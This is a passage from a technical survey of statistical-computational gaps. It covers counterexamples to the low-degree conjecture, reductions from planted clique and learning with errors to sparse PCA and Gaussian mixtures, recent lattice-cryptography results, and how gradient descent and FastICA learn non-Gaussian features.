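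Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, tested the conjecture's conditions with error-correcting codes. A code is a set of strings that differ enough for a decoder to recover the original string after some of its bits change. In a suitable code, the bits of a random codeword are independent and fair at any small enough set of positions, and the set can be as large as a constant fraction of the length. Every polynomial of degree no larger than that set size then has the same average on codewords as on random strings. But a decoder easily tells the two apart, because a slightly corrupted codeword is close to some codeword and a random string is not. The code depends on the order of its positions, so this example violates the symmetry condition and shows that the conjecture needs it.

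Holmgren and Wein's other example disproved the conjecture as Hopkins had stated it for real-valued data. One real number can encode both a position label and the data for that position, so shuffling the numbers loses no information, and resampling a few of them leaves the rest exact. Holmgren and Wein proposed adding a little Gaussian noise to every number instead of resampling a few, which prevents this encoding from working.

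### Hiding a code in a graph

Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, built a code that survives both relabelling and noise:

1. Choose a random polynomial p of degree below m over a finite field with about N elements.
2. Set aside about 2 log₂ N special vertices. For each of N/2 other vertices, choose a random field element a and write a and p(a) in binary, using the edges to the special vertices as bits.
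3. Fill in the rest of the graph with coin tosses and shuffle the vertex labels.

Since m values are needed to determine p, any m − 1 entries of the graph are independent fair bits. The advantage is exactly zero up to degree N^(1−6ρ).

An algorithm can detect the structure by trying every guess for the special vertices in order and reading off the pairs (a, p(a)) for each guess. A list-decoding algorithm then looks for a polynomial that fits unusually many pairs, which works even if most pairs are wrong. For N = 1,000,000, each pair occupies about 40 bits, and at ρ = 0.01 the noise affects none of the bits in about two thirds of the pairs. There are N^O(log N) guesses, so the running time is quasi-polynomial, far below the nearly exponential time predicted from the degree. This result disproved the general version of the conjecture but not the polynomial-time version.

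Buhai and colleagues also found a problem where the largest eigenvalue reveals the structure but low-degree polynomials fail to detect it. Eigenvalue methods correspond to polynomials of degree about log N only when the planted eigenvalue exceeds the others by a constant factor. For N = 10,000, the earlier calculation gives a required degree of 98 for an excess of 10% and about 9,200 for an excess of 0.1%. In their example, all eigenvalues are zero or negative under the null distribution, and one is slightly positive under the planted distribution. The low-degree advantage vanishes up to degree about N^(1/3). Hopkins's conjecture does not cover this case because the null entries depend on one another, but researchers have often applied the low-degree method to such problems.

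### Mao's rank test

*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) disproved the remaining version. In the planted graph, every vertex has a hidden string of length proportional to log N, and a random rule decides whether to join two vertices based on their strings. With one vertex fixed, the rule is a polynomial modulo 2 of degree at most r in the bits of the other vertex's string. Mao chooses the strings and the family of rules so that any set of up to about (log N)^(r−1) edges consists of independent fair bits. For r ≥ 3, this makes the advantage zero at the degree the conjecture requires.

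The test looks for a shortage of independent columns in a matrix:

1. Choose a number of vertices proportional to log N as anchors, and about √N other vertices.
2. For each of the other vertices, write a column of bits that records which anchors it is joined to.
3. Extend the column with the products of all small groups of its bits, where the largest group size is a small multiple of log N.
4. Place the extended columns side by side and compute the rank modulo 2 by Gaussian elimination.
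5. Report a planted graph if the rank is less than the number of columns.

Under the null, the extended columns are almost always linearly independent. Under the noiseless planted distribution, each bit in a column is a low-degree polynomial in the vertex's hidden string. A product of ℓ such bits has degree at most rℓ, so every entry is a combination of the same set of monomials. With the right constants, there are fewer monomials than columns, so the columns are linearly dependent.

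Noise does not remove this rank deficiency. Suppose there are 1,000 columns and 60 anchors, the undamaged columns span at most 200 dimensions, and ρ = 0.01. Noise leaves about 55% of the columns intact, since 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55. These roughly 550 columns contribute at most 200 to the rank, and the other 450 contribute at most one each, so the rank is at most about 650, well below 1,000. The parity algorithm fails under noise because it needs around d correct strings at once. Here each column depends on only about log N edges, so enough columns stay intact, and the damaged columns do not affect the linear dependence among them.

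The test works for all sufficiently small ρ and takes on the order of N² steps, about as long as reading the graph. Mao extends the result to higher-order arrays and to Gaussian data. The construction came out of discussions with GPT-5.6, after GPT-5.4 had answered that Mao's earlier approach could not combine symmetry with efficient decoding.

### What low-degree bounds still imply

One response is to prove what a small advantage rules out. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) does this for strings of n bits under a stronger symmetry, in which reordering the positions in any way leaves the planted distribution unchanged. If the advantage tends to zero at a degree of order log n, then after noise is added, no test of any kind can distinguish the planted string from independent coin tosses. The theorem is possible because, under this symmetry,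 only the number of ones can carry information.

That theorem supports the low-degree method but cannot establish a gap, because in these problems low-degree polynomials fail only where unlimited computation also fails. Relabelling the vertices of a graph produces only some of the possible reorderings of its edges, so examples like Mao's remain possible. For symmetric matrices with Gaussian noise, Hsieh and colleagues prove the weaker result that if the advantage is small, the signed count of any fixed pattern also fails. Their result would have to allow patterns whose size grows like log N to cover eigenvalue methods.

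Another response is that natural statistical problems lack the algebraic structure that the counterexamples use. The track record supports this, and Mao's graphs look artificial. The proof shows that suitable hidden strings exist, but nobody knows how to construct them in polynomial time. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that an efficient algorithm can still detect after noise is added, but no one has found a natural condition that does this. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) still uses a version of the conjecture as a heuristic, while noting that counterexamples exist.

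Buhai and colleagues distinguish well-studied problems from new ones, which seems right. For planted clique, the low-degree bound is only part of the case for hardness, and decades of failed attempts to find an efficient algorithm are perhaps as strong as any evidence. For a new problem that few people have tried to solve, such as a proposed basis for an encryption scheme, the bound may be nearly all the evidence there is, so they advise much more caution.

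### A natural problem that low-degree polynomials get wrong

Robust subspace recovery is a harder test for the natural-problem defence. A fraction α of the samples lie in an unknown low-dimensional subspace, and the rest are spread over the whole space. In *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (March 2026), Jia and Vijayaraghavan found that the low-degree method can fail even when the subspace is just the origin. Each sample from their null distribution is drawn from N(0, λ²I), with its own random scale λ drawn from N(0, 1). The planted distribution is the same, except that each sample is exactly zero with probability α.

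With 10,000 samples and α = 0.001, about ten samples sit at the origin, where the null almost surely puts none, so a test that checks for samples there will succeed. But the paper's argument limits the advantage to about 0.13 for polynomials of degree 10 and 0.27 for degree 100. The random scale already produces many samples of small norm, and a low-degree polynomial cannot change sharply between them and the origin. At degree 10, its value at the origin is at most 1.3 standard deviations from its average. Ten such samples therefore shift a sum over the data by at most about 13 standard deviations of a single term, while the sum of 10,000 terms fluctuates by about 100 of the same units, which gives the limit of 0.13.

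The choice of null causes the failure. With a standard Gaussian null in 100 dimensions, nearly all samples have length close to 10, so a sample at the origin is extremely unusual. A degree-6 polynomial then reaches an advantage of about 15 on the same ten samples.

The prediction also fails when the data are noisy. When the hidden subspace is a line, the algorithm rescales every sample to length 1 and looks for a nearly parallel pair. It flags a pair if the cosine of the angle between the two samples is above 0.75 in absolute value. In 100 dimensions, that value is typically about 0.1 for two random directions, so a false alarm is extremely unlikely even among the 50 million pairs from 10,000 null samples. Jia and Vijayaraghavan prove that, for large enough d, the test works even if an adversary moves every sample by up to 6% of its length and null samples randomly replace a constant fraction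 of the data.

The example does not formally contradict Hopkins's conjecture, because the coordinates of a null sample share the same λ and so are not independent. The paper's strongest low-degree bound also applies to the version with samples at the origin. For the line, the moments provably match up to an order that grows slightly more slowly than √log d. Still, nothing in the problem resembles a code or an equation modulo 2, and the algorithm tolerates substantial noise. A lack of algebraic structure is therefore not enough to make a low-degree prediction reliable.

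An SQ analysis would have avoided the mistake for samples at the origin, since one query can estimate the fraction of samples very close to zero. For samples on the line, Jia and Vijayaraghavan conjecture that SQ algorithms also fail. The successful test compares samples with one another, which SQ algorithms cannot do directly.

### Checks to run on a claimed gap

These cases suggest several tests, most of them cheap:

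1. Add noise. Resample a small fixed fraction of binary entries, or add a little Gaussian noise to every real number. If a fast algorithm succeeds only without noise, the gap may still hold for the noisy problem, and the claim should say so.
2. Look for exact relations, such as equations modulo a prime or a direction along which the data take only a few values. Run LLL at high precision on the linear relations among d + 1 or 2d samples.
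3. Compute the ranks of small blocks of the data, in modular as well as ordinary arithmetic, and compare them with pure noise of the same shape. Repeat this after adding products of entries, because the plain matrix can have full rank, as the small blocks in Mao's test usually do before step 3. If a shortage persists after resampling, look for an algorithm that exploits it.
4. Search small groups of samples for near-duplicates, nearly parallel pairs and points unusually close to the origin. Checking all pairs takes only about n² comparisons.
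5. Compute the largest eigenvalue directly if the planted one exceeds the rest by a margin that shrinks as the problem grows. A bound at degree log N does not cover that case.

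## Reductions from problems assumed to be hard

SQ and low-degree bounds each apply to one class of algorithms, and the algorithms that beat them came from outside that class. A reduction applies to every fast algorithm, but it requires assuming that some other problem is hard. It is an efficient procedure that converts data for that problem, the source, into data for the problem under study, the target. Running the conversion and then a fast algorithm for the target would solve the source problem quickly, which contradicts the assumption. The direction matters because converting sparse PCA into planted clique would show only that sparse PCA is no harder than planted clique.

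### Random instances must stay random

A reduction between random problems has to output data that look like a typical draw from the target distribution. It must turn null data into null data and planted data into planted data, even though it cannot determine which kind it has received. The usual reductions for proving NP-hardness don't help here because they typically turn a logical formula into a graph built from special components, which looks nothing like a random graph.

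Lou, Bresler and Pananjady (2025), in *Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs*, require a reduction to run in time polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε. For every possible value of the hidden parameter, its output must be within total variation distance ε of the target distribution with the same parameter. Replacing target data with converted data then changes the probability of any answer by at most ε. With ε = 0.01, a detector that errs 5% of the time on genuine target data errs at most 6% of the time on converted data.

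### From a hidden clique to a sparse direction

Berthet and Rigollet's 2013 reduction turns a graph into a data set for sparse PCA. It is simplest to describe when each of the N vertices joins the clique independently with probability K/N:

1. Split the vertices at random into two halves. The left vertices will be coordinates and the right vertices will be samples. Discard all edges within a half.
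2. For each right vertex, write a column with +1 for every left vertex it is joined to and −1 for every other left vertex.
3. Multiply each column by its own random sign.
4. Discard a random share of the rows if the target calls for a sparser direction. Then add rows of random signs until there are d coordinates, and shuffle the rows.

Under the null, every mark is a fair coin toss, so the columns are independent samples of pure sign noise with identity covariance. Under the planted distribution, let s be the number of remaining rows that belong to the clique, and let v be the unit vector with entries 1/√s on those rows. A column from a clique vertex has the same sign in all s rows, which makes (v·x)² equal to s. For any other column the average of (v·x)² is 1. The variance along v is therefore

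1 + (K/N)(s − 1),

and the data contain a sparse direction of raised variance.

The first and third steps ensure that the output has the right distribution. If the procedure used the whole graph, the mark for each pair of vertices would appear twice, and the samples would depend on one another even under the null. Without the random signs, the clique rows would have a positive mean, and a test could detect this mean instead of a sparse direction.

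With N = 2,000,000 and K = 1,000, the output has a million samples in a million dimensions, with s ≈ 500 and a variance of about 1.25 along v. By the earlier formula, s log d/β², exhaustive search needs about 110,000 samples, so the data contain enough information. A fast method could look for correlated pairs of coordinates, but two clique coordinates have a correlation of only 0.0005, while the largest chance correlation among half a trillion pairs is about 0.007. The method would need about 200 million samples for the true correlations to exceed the chance ones.

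For K close to √N, the excess variance β is about s/√n, ignoring constants. The known fast algorithms for sparse PCA stop working at this value, apart from a logarithmic factor. So if the planted clique conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on them by a fixed power of n, for any s up to order √n.

The reduction needs nearly the full strength of the planted clique conjecture. If planted clique were hard only for K up to N^α, with α below 1/2, β would fall to about s/n^(1−α). The data would then contain enough information only if s were above n^(1−2α), but s cannot exceed the clique size, which is about n^α. These conditions conflict when α ≤ 1/3, so the reduction shows no gap in that range.

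### Getting to Gaussian data

The output consists of signs, so each coordinate has variance exactly 1, whereas the relevant coordinates in the Gaussian spiked model have variance 1 + β/s. Berthet and Rigollet stated their theorem for a broad class of distributions that includes the sign data, so it leaves open whether the Gaussian model itself is hard. Two further conversions remove most of the difference between the sign data and the Gaussian model.

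The first one replaces each mark in the table from step 2 with a real number. A fair coin toss should become a draw from N(0, 1), and a mark that is always +1 should become a draw from N(μ, 1), but the input doesn't indicate which marks are which. The procedure therefore replaces every +1 with a draw from N(μ, 1) and every −1 with a draw from the density 2φ(x) − φ(x − μ), where φ is the density of N(0, 1). A fair coin then gives the average of the two densities, which is φ. For μ = 0.1, the second density is negative only for x above about 7. Cutting it off there causes an error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per entry, or at most about 0.04 in total variation over the 10¹² entries of the example.

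The second conversion applies a random rotation that mixes the samples. The rotation doesn't change the distribution of independent Gaussian noise, but it spreads the clique's contribution from about 500 samples to all million, giving each a small random multiple of v. A small share of the rotated samples are then close to independent draws from N(0, I + βvvᵀ), with β about μ²sK/N. Since μ only has to shrink like 1/√log N, the loss is a logarithmic factor in theory, but at the size of the example it is a factor of 100, which destroys the signal.

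Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, gave lower bounds that match the known algorithms in the Gaussian spiked model at every level of sparsity. Their bounds also depend much less than earlier ones on the exact form of the planted clique conjecture. Even if planted clique is hard only for cliques of size up to N^α, for some fixed α between 0 and 1/2, the bounds stay tight for sparsity s below n^(α/3). A polynomial improvement for sparse PCA at small s would therefore imply much faster algorithms for planted clique than researchers expect.

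### Starting from Gaussian data

Exhaustive search solves planted clique in N^O(log N) steps, so no reduction from it can show that a problem takes longer than quasi-polynomial time. The 2025 work by Lou and colleagues starts from Gaussian data instead, which allows direct reductions from one statistical problem to another.

The core of the method is a new procedure for a single number. Given one draw X from N(θ, 1) with θ unknown, it must produce a draw from another distribution with the same θ, such as N(f(θ), σ²). For a large class of functions f, it needs a variance σ² that grows only like a power of log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error. Simply adding fresh noise to f(X) requires a variance that grows like a power of 1/ε, because one draw is too little to estimate θ and the noise must hide the difference between f(X) and f(θ). For example, if f(θ) = θ² and θ = 3, X² typically misses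 9 by about 6, and the noise must be much larger than that.

Lou and colleagues use an entry-by-entry reduction to show that the computational barrier for tensor PCA persists when the noise is not Gaussian, including for some heavy-tailed distributions such as Student's t. They also give the first reduction for sparse phase retrieval, where the task is to recover an s-sparse vector v from noisy values of (x·v)². Cai and colleagues conjectured in 2016 that fast algorithms for this problem need about s² samples, compared with about s when computation is unlimited. The reduction starts from a sparse regression problem in which each response has a hidden random sign. The hardness of that problem rests on secret-leakage planted clique, a version of planted clique that gives the algorithm partial information about the clique's location.

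Another of their reductions converts a sparse rank-one matrix with entries of both signs into one with only non-negative entries. Researchers conjecture that the source problem takes exponential time at some signal strengths, and reductions from planted clique cannot show hardness this strong.

### Learning with errors

For Gaussian mixtures, the most useful source is learning with errors (LWE). It hides a vector w of ℓ whole numbers modulo q. Each sample consists of a uniformly random vector a and the number

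b = a·w + e (mod q),

where e is a small random error. With q = 17, w = (3, 5), a = (4, 7) and e = 1, for instance, a·w is 47, which leaves remainder 13, so b = 14. The task is to tell such pairs from pairs in which b is uniformly random. As with noisy parities, the errors defeat Gaussian elimination.

Unlike planted clique, LWE has a proven link between its average-case hardness and the hardness of worst-case problems. Regev proved in 2005 that a fast algorithm for random LWE instances would yield a fast quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in every lattice, a problem that people have studied for decades. Later work gave versions of this result without quantum computation.

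Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang (2021) introduced a version for real-valued data in *Continuous LWE*. Here x is a draw from N(0, I) in d dimensions, v is a secret unit vector, and

z = γ(v·x) + e (mod 1).

Under the null, z is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of x. The reduction to an unsupervised problem keeps only the samples with z close to 0, then discards z. Under the alternative, γ(v·x) is close to a whole number for these samples, so they lie in thin parallel layers 1/γ apart and are standard Gaussian in all directions perpendicular to v. Under the null, the remaining samples are a random subset of the originals and are still draws from N(0, I).

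The result is non-Gaussian component analysis with a noisy hidden direction. The distribution A along v is a row of equally spaced narrow Gaussians whose weights follow a bell curve, so the data again form parallel pancakes.

The quadrature points used for the SQ bound match a fixed number of moments exactly, while the equally spaced layers match them with a tiny error. With γ = 1 and infinitely thin layers, the centres are the whole numbers, and the variance along v is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ below 1. With γ = 2, it differs from 1 by about 10⁻³². In general the difference is of order γ² exp(−2π²γ²), so a test based on the covariance matrix needs a number of samples exponential in γ². Bruna and colleagues used this difference to design an algorithm whose running time is subexponential in d when γ is well below √d. Their hardness proof requires γ to be at least of order √d.

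Polynomially many samples almost never fall more than about √log d standard deviations from the centre, so a reduction needs only about γ√log d layers as mixture components. When γ is of order √d, that is roughly √d components. An algorithm that estimates the density of such a mixture can also distinguish it from N(0, I). Bruna and colleagues conclude that a polynomial-time density estimator for mixtures of this size would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems.

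The error e sets the thickness of the layers relative to their spacing. It can be as small as a fixed power of 1/d, which makes the components almost disjoint. The LLL lattice-reduction algorithm solves the problem only when the layers are exponentially thin.

### Fewer components

Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, lowered the number of components by reducing directly from ordinary LWE. In outline:

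1. Convert an LWE instance with ℓ unknowns into one with d unknowns whose secret w has only r non-zero entries, each 1 or −1. The errors grow only by a factor of order √r.
2. Divide everything by q, so that each coordinate of a lies between 0 and 1, and add a little noise to fill the spaces between multiples of 1/q.
3. Replace each coordinate with a random real number that has the same fractional part, chosen so that the result is Gaussian. This is possible because a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, reduced modulo 1, is uniform to within about one part in 200 million. A slightly wider Gaussian reduces the error further.

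The entries of w are integers, so step 3 changes w·x by an integer and the equation still holds modulo 1. The output is continuous LWE with v = w/√r and γ = √r, or slightly more for the wider Gaussian. If r = 100, the layers are 0.1 apart, and about 80 of them lie within four standard deviations of the centre.

A sparser secret thus means fewer components, but there must be about as many sparse secrets as original ones, so r log d must be about ℓ log q. How small ℓ can be depends on how hard LWE is assumed to be. If LWE is assumed only to have no polynomial-time algorithm, ℓ must be a power of d, but the exponent can be an arbitrarily small positive constant. If LWE is assumed to take time exponential in ℓ, then ℓ can be as small as (log d)^(1+ε) for a small constant ε > 0, because 2^ℓ then exceeds every polynomial in d.

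| Basis for the bound | Number of components | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| SQ argument, no assumption | k up to about d^(1/8) | SQ algorithms need time d^Ω(k) |
| Worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | About √d | No polynomial-time algorithm |
| LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm | d^c, for any constant c > 0 | No polynomial-time algorithm |
| LWE takes exponential time | About log d | Quasi-polynomial time, given polynomially many samples |

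The SQ bound is super-polynomial whenever k grows with d, no matter how slowly, but there is no matching result from LWE for k = log log d. The LWE results, however, cover every algorithm, including lattice reduction and methods that compare samples with one another. At about log d components, the two approaches roughly agree, since d^Ω(log d) is also quasi-polynomial. I trust the mixture gap more than most others because the two bounds come from unrelated arguments and no known algorithm contradicts either.

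### The assumptions in December 2026

No one has refuted the planted clique conjecture this year. Ghosal and colleagues based their November encryption scheme on a version that rules out longer running times than the standard conjecture but only needs to hold for small cliques. They assume that for some constants α between 0 and 1 and δ between 0 and 1/2, no algorithm running in N^O(log^α N) steps reliably detects a clique of size N^δ. Values of α and δ as small as 0.001 are enough. The scheme also needs a second assumption, about sparse linear equations modulo a large prime with occasional errors. No one knows how to build public-key encryption from either assumption alone with these parameters.

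The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October, held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Mazor and Pass have since published an elementary refutation. Some gap results relied on the hypothesis. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) studies a supervised problem in which few samples suffice but the known algorithms take time exponential in roughly the inverse square of the margin. The paper used the hypothesis to prove that this running time is nearly necessary. That conclusion is now unsupported, although the problem may still be that hard.

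The SQ bounds are unconditional, and the reductions from planted clique and LWE do not use the exponential time hypothesis. The supervised gap that Daniely and colleagues proved in 2013 assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can refute random 3-SAT formulas. A slightly subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would not contradict that assumption. The result for log d mixture components does assume exponential hardness, but of LWE rather than 3-SAT. Writing ℓ LWE equations in ℓ unknowns as a 3-SAT formula takes on the order of ℓ² variables or more, so an algorithm only slightly subexponential in the number of variables would be no faster than trying every secret.

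By contrast, OpenAI proved another worst-case conjecture, the Unique Games Conjecture, in October, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are NP-hard even to approximate, but only in the worst case.

### Which lattices the mixture results use

On November 30, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that one gives a quantum algorithm for structured lattices and the other three strengthen confidence in unstructured ones.

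Ordinary LWE draws each coefficient vector a independently. The structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, generate a block of equations from one vector by rotating its entries and changing some signs, which makes encryption keys shorter. The block size is called the degree, and the number of blocks in the secret is called the rank. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use this structure with degree 256.

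For a fixed rank, the new algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time in the degree. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers who had seen the results two weeks earlier, estimates that attacking even the smallest standard settings with it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Known attacks need far fewer operations but are still impractical. The standards also increase security by raising the rank while keeping the degree at 256, and the algorithm's running time is exponential in a power of the rank. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the speed-up appears only at degrees far above those in use.

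*Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), written just before the release, concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers. After seeing the paper, Aaronson added that the effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on the rank. Tsai (2026) quotes this update in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

The new quantum algorithm does not affect the mixture results, because their reductions use unstructured lattices. Bruna and colleagues start from worst-case problems on general lattices, and Gupte and colleagues start from ordinary LWE. Structured LWE would be a poor substitute because each equation becomes one data point, and rotated copies of the same vector would not give independent samples. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and no better classical attack on mainstream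 systems, structured or unstructured. The panel also mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices that run slightly faster than exponential time and build on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

A fast quantum algorithm for ordinary LWE would undermine more of the hardness evidence, but not every mixture result. The 2021 argument would no longer be evidence of hardness, because it shows only that a fast mixture algorithm yields a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. The 2022 reduction is classical, so a fast classical algorithm for mixtures would still give a fast classical algorithm for LWE, which the quantum algorithm would not provide.

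Such an attack seemed possible for about two weeks this summer. Simon (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, claimed a method that would have solved LWE in polynomial time on a quantum computer. The security company Keyfactor reports that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry then proved that the argument cannot lead to an efficient algorithm.

Confidence in all these assumptions comes largely from a public record of failed attacks, and that record may now be less complete. Zvi (2026) notes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that OpenAI and Anthropic hold unpublished cryptographic findings distinct from the lattice papers. CIRG has asked the companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each.

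## What networks trained by gradient descent can find in unlabelled data

In gradient descent, a loss function scores the network on each sample, and the gradient lists how the score would change if each weight changed slightly. Each training step averages the gradients over a batch of samples and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The data influence the network only through these averages, which suggests that the limits on SQ algorithms also apply to training. Whether they do depends on the batch size and the precision of the arithmetic.

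### Gradients as statistical queries

The gradient of a network with p weights has p entries. While the weights are fixed, each entry is the average, over the data, of a fixed function of a single data point, which is the quantity a statistical query estimates. Training for T steps therefore makes Tp queries, and later queries depend on earlier answers through the weights.

Gradient descent can also answer any SQ query, given a suitable model, so it is at least as powerful as SQ algorithms. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out when it is more powerful. They clip each entry of a sample's gradient to between −1 and 1, average over a batch of b fresh samples, and round the result to a multiple of ρ. Their theorems concern networks that predict labels, but the comparison depends only on how accurate these averages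 are.

- If bρ² is larger than a constant times log(Tp), the batch average is so close to the true average that the rounding hides the difference. Training is then no more powerful than an SQ algorithm with tolerance ρ/8.
- If bρ is below 1/8, gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that works from samples, including Gaussian elimination.

For ρ = 0.001, the imitation works for batches of fewer than 125 samples and the SQ limits apply to batches of more than a million times a logarithmic factor, but nobody knows what happens at batch sizes in between.

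Adding random noise with standard deviation σ to the gradients has much the same effect as rounding, because the noise hides differences much smaller than σ. So if the batches are large enough to keep the total sampling error small compared with σ, the SQ bounds apply even with exact arithmetic.

### How small batches escape the bounds

The imitation works because a precise average over a small batch reveals individual samples. Suppose a batch contains 100 strings of bits. The fraction that start with a 1 is a multiple of 0.01, so an estimate with an error below 0.005 gives the exact count. The algorithm picks 0 or 1 as the first bit, each with probability proportional to its count. It then draws a new batch, considers only the strings that start with the chosen bit, and picks the second bit the same way. Eventually only one string in a batch matches all the bits chosen so far. Each remaining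 bit of that string changes an average by 0 or 0.01, so a single gradient reveals all of them. Repeating the procedure collects as many samples as the imitated algorithm needs.

Every step can use the same m samples instead of a fresh batch if the precision is finer than 1/(8m), which is about 10⁻⁷ for a million samples.

This construction needs a specially designed network, whose initial weights encode the whole algorithm as a circuit and whose activation functions have flat stretches that keep training from disturbing it. Abbe and colleagues write that the construction "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice". They also mention evidence that a mild restriction, such as requiring the network's initial output to be near zero, can greatly change what gradient descent can learn. Small batches therefore don't automatically let ordinary networks get around the SQ bounds.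 Researchers have to analyse ordinary training directly to find out what it achieves, and so far they can do this only for very simple networks and data.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the directions in which data are least Gaussian. On small patches of photographs, it finds filters that respond to edges at a particular place and angle. Image-recognition networks develop similar filters in their first layer. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) therefore uses ICA as a simple model of how networks learn features.

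Their data have one non-Gaussian direction v:

x = S(√β·νv + z),

where z is standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions, ν is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and β is the strength of the signal. The matrix S shrinks the data along v until the variance there is 1, a step called whitening. For β = 9 the result is exactly the pair of parallel pancakes used as an example earlier, so the gap is again between about d and d² samples.

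ICA searches for a unit vector w that maximises or minimises the average of G(w·x), where the contrast function G measures how far the projected data are from Gaussian. A classical choice is the excess kurtosis, G(s) = s⁴ − 3, which averages to 0 for Gaussian data with variance 1. Most users prefer functions such as G(s) = −exp(−s²/2), which are less sensitive to outliers.

### Why training starts slowly

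Plain stochastic gradient descent uses one new sample per step and rescales w to length 1 after each step. In this model it makes almost no progress for a long time. The reason is easiest to follow for d = 100, ignoring constant factors:

1. A random starting vector w has an overlap α = w·v of about 1/√d, or 0.1.
2. The average loss depends only on α. Because the first three moments of the data match a Gaussian, its expansion in powers of α has no terms of order 1, 2 or 3, and the first useful term is α⁴. Theorists call this lowest order the information exponent.
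3. The slope that pulls w towards v is proportional to α³, which is 0.001 at the start. If the variance along v differed from 1, there would be an α² term and the slope would be 0.1.
4. Each sample's gradient is mostly random, with length about √d. A step of size η therefore adds a random vector of length η√d, and rescaling w then reduces α by about η²dα. The gain, ηα³, is larger than this reduction only if η is below α²/d = 1/d², or 0.0001.
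5. With steps this small, α grows by 10⁻⁷ per step, so doubling it takes about d³, or a million, steps and samples.

When the signal is in the variance, the same calculation allows steps of size 1/d, and α doubles about every d steps. Ricci and colleagues make the estimate for ICA precise by applying an earlier theorem. They show that plain stochastic gradient descent finds v from about d³ log² d samples and fails with far fewer than d³.

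### FastICA and smoothing

FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, takes a few large steps, each of which uses the whole data set. It replaces w with

average of x·G′(w·x) − (average of G″(w·x))·w

and rescales the result to length 1. The second term cancels the part of the first that merely points back along w. Without it, one step would leave the overlap near its random starting level even with unlimited data.

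The update contains a signal of size α³, or d^(−3/2), along v and sampling noise of length about √(d/n). The signal exceeds the noise once n is above d⁴. Ricci and colleagues prove that on the order of d⁴ samples are enough to find v in one step, and that with fewer than d³ the first step does no better than a random guess.

The theorem covers only the first step, so it does not show that FastICA always needs d⁴ samples. By the same estimate, a few steps on fresh batches somewhat larger than d³ should also succeed, since each step starts from a larger overlap than the last. The simulations, with d = 50, are consistent with this. FastICA made no progress on batches of d² = 2,500 samples, recovered v slowly and erratically on batches of about 270,000, and recovered it reliably within a few steps on batches of d⁴ = 6.25 million.

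Stochastic gradient descent can learn from d² samples if it uses a smoothed loss. Smoothing replaces the loss at w with its average over vectors w + λz, rescaled to length 1, where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. The best λ is about d^(1/4), so for d = 100 the perturbation is roughly three times as long as w. Averaging over such distant points weakens the signal but can weaken the noise more.

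Whether smoothing reduces the number of samples needed depends on the contrast function. Standard choices such as −exp(−s²/2) partly measure variance, which carries no signal in whitened data but adds noise that smoothing cannot remove fast enough, so the number of samples needed remains of order d³. The fourth Hermite polynomial, s⁴ − 6s² + 3, has no variance component, and its average over whitened data equals the excess kurtosis. With this function, smoothing reduces the number of samples needed to about d².

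| Method | Samples, ignoring constants and logarithms | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d | 100 |
| Best polynomial-time methods | d² | 10⁴ |
| Smoothed gradient descent, fourth Hermite polynomial | d² | 10⁴ |
| Smoothed gradient descent, standard contrast function | d³ | 10⁶ |
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | d³ | 10⁶ |
| FastICA, in one step | d⁴ | 10⁸ |

The gap between d and d² samples remains, but most of the common methods' sample requirement comes from the methods themselves. Ricci and colleagues point out that choosing the ideal contrast function requires knowing which moment of the data carries the signal, which users normally do not know. Auddy and Yuan instead give FastICA a better starting vector, which they can compute from about d² samples.

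### Tests on photographs

FastICA did better on patches of ImageNet photographs than the model predicts. It made no progress with 2d samples, but with 2d² it found a non-Gaussian direction from the start.

Ricci and colleagues tested several explanations. Photographs have informative third moments, but the usual contrast functions are symmetric, so they cannot detect them. In simulations, replacing ν with a longer-tailed variable, to match image data, increased the random variation but did not change the scaling. The most likely explanation is that photographs are strongly non-Gaussian. The fourth moment along an edge filter was more than twice that along a random direction, though the estimate had not settled at the patch sizes they tried.

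They also followed three image-recognition networks during training. For roughly the first 1,000 steps, the outputs of the first-layer filters were close to Gaussian. Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, their excess kurtosis rose sharply and the edge filters appeared. These networks learned from labels, so the resemblance to ICA does not prove that the same mechanism produced the filters.

### Trained features against fixed ones

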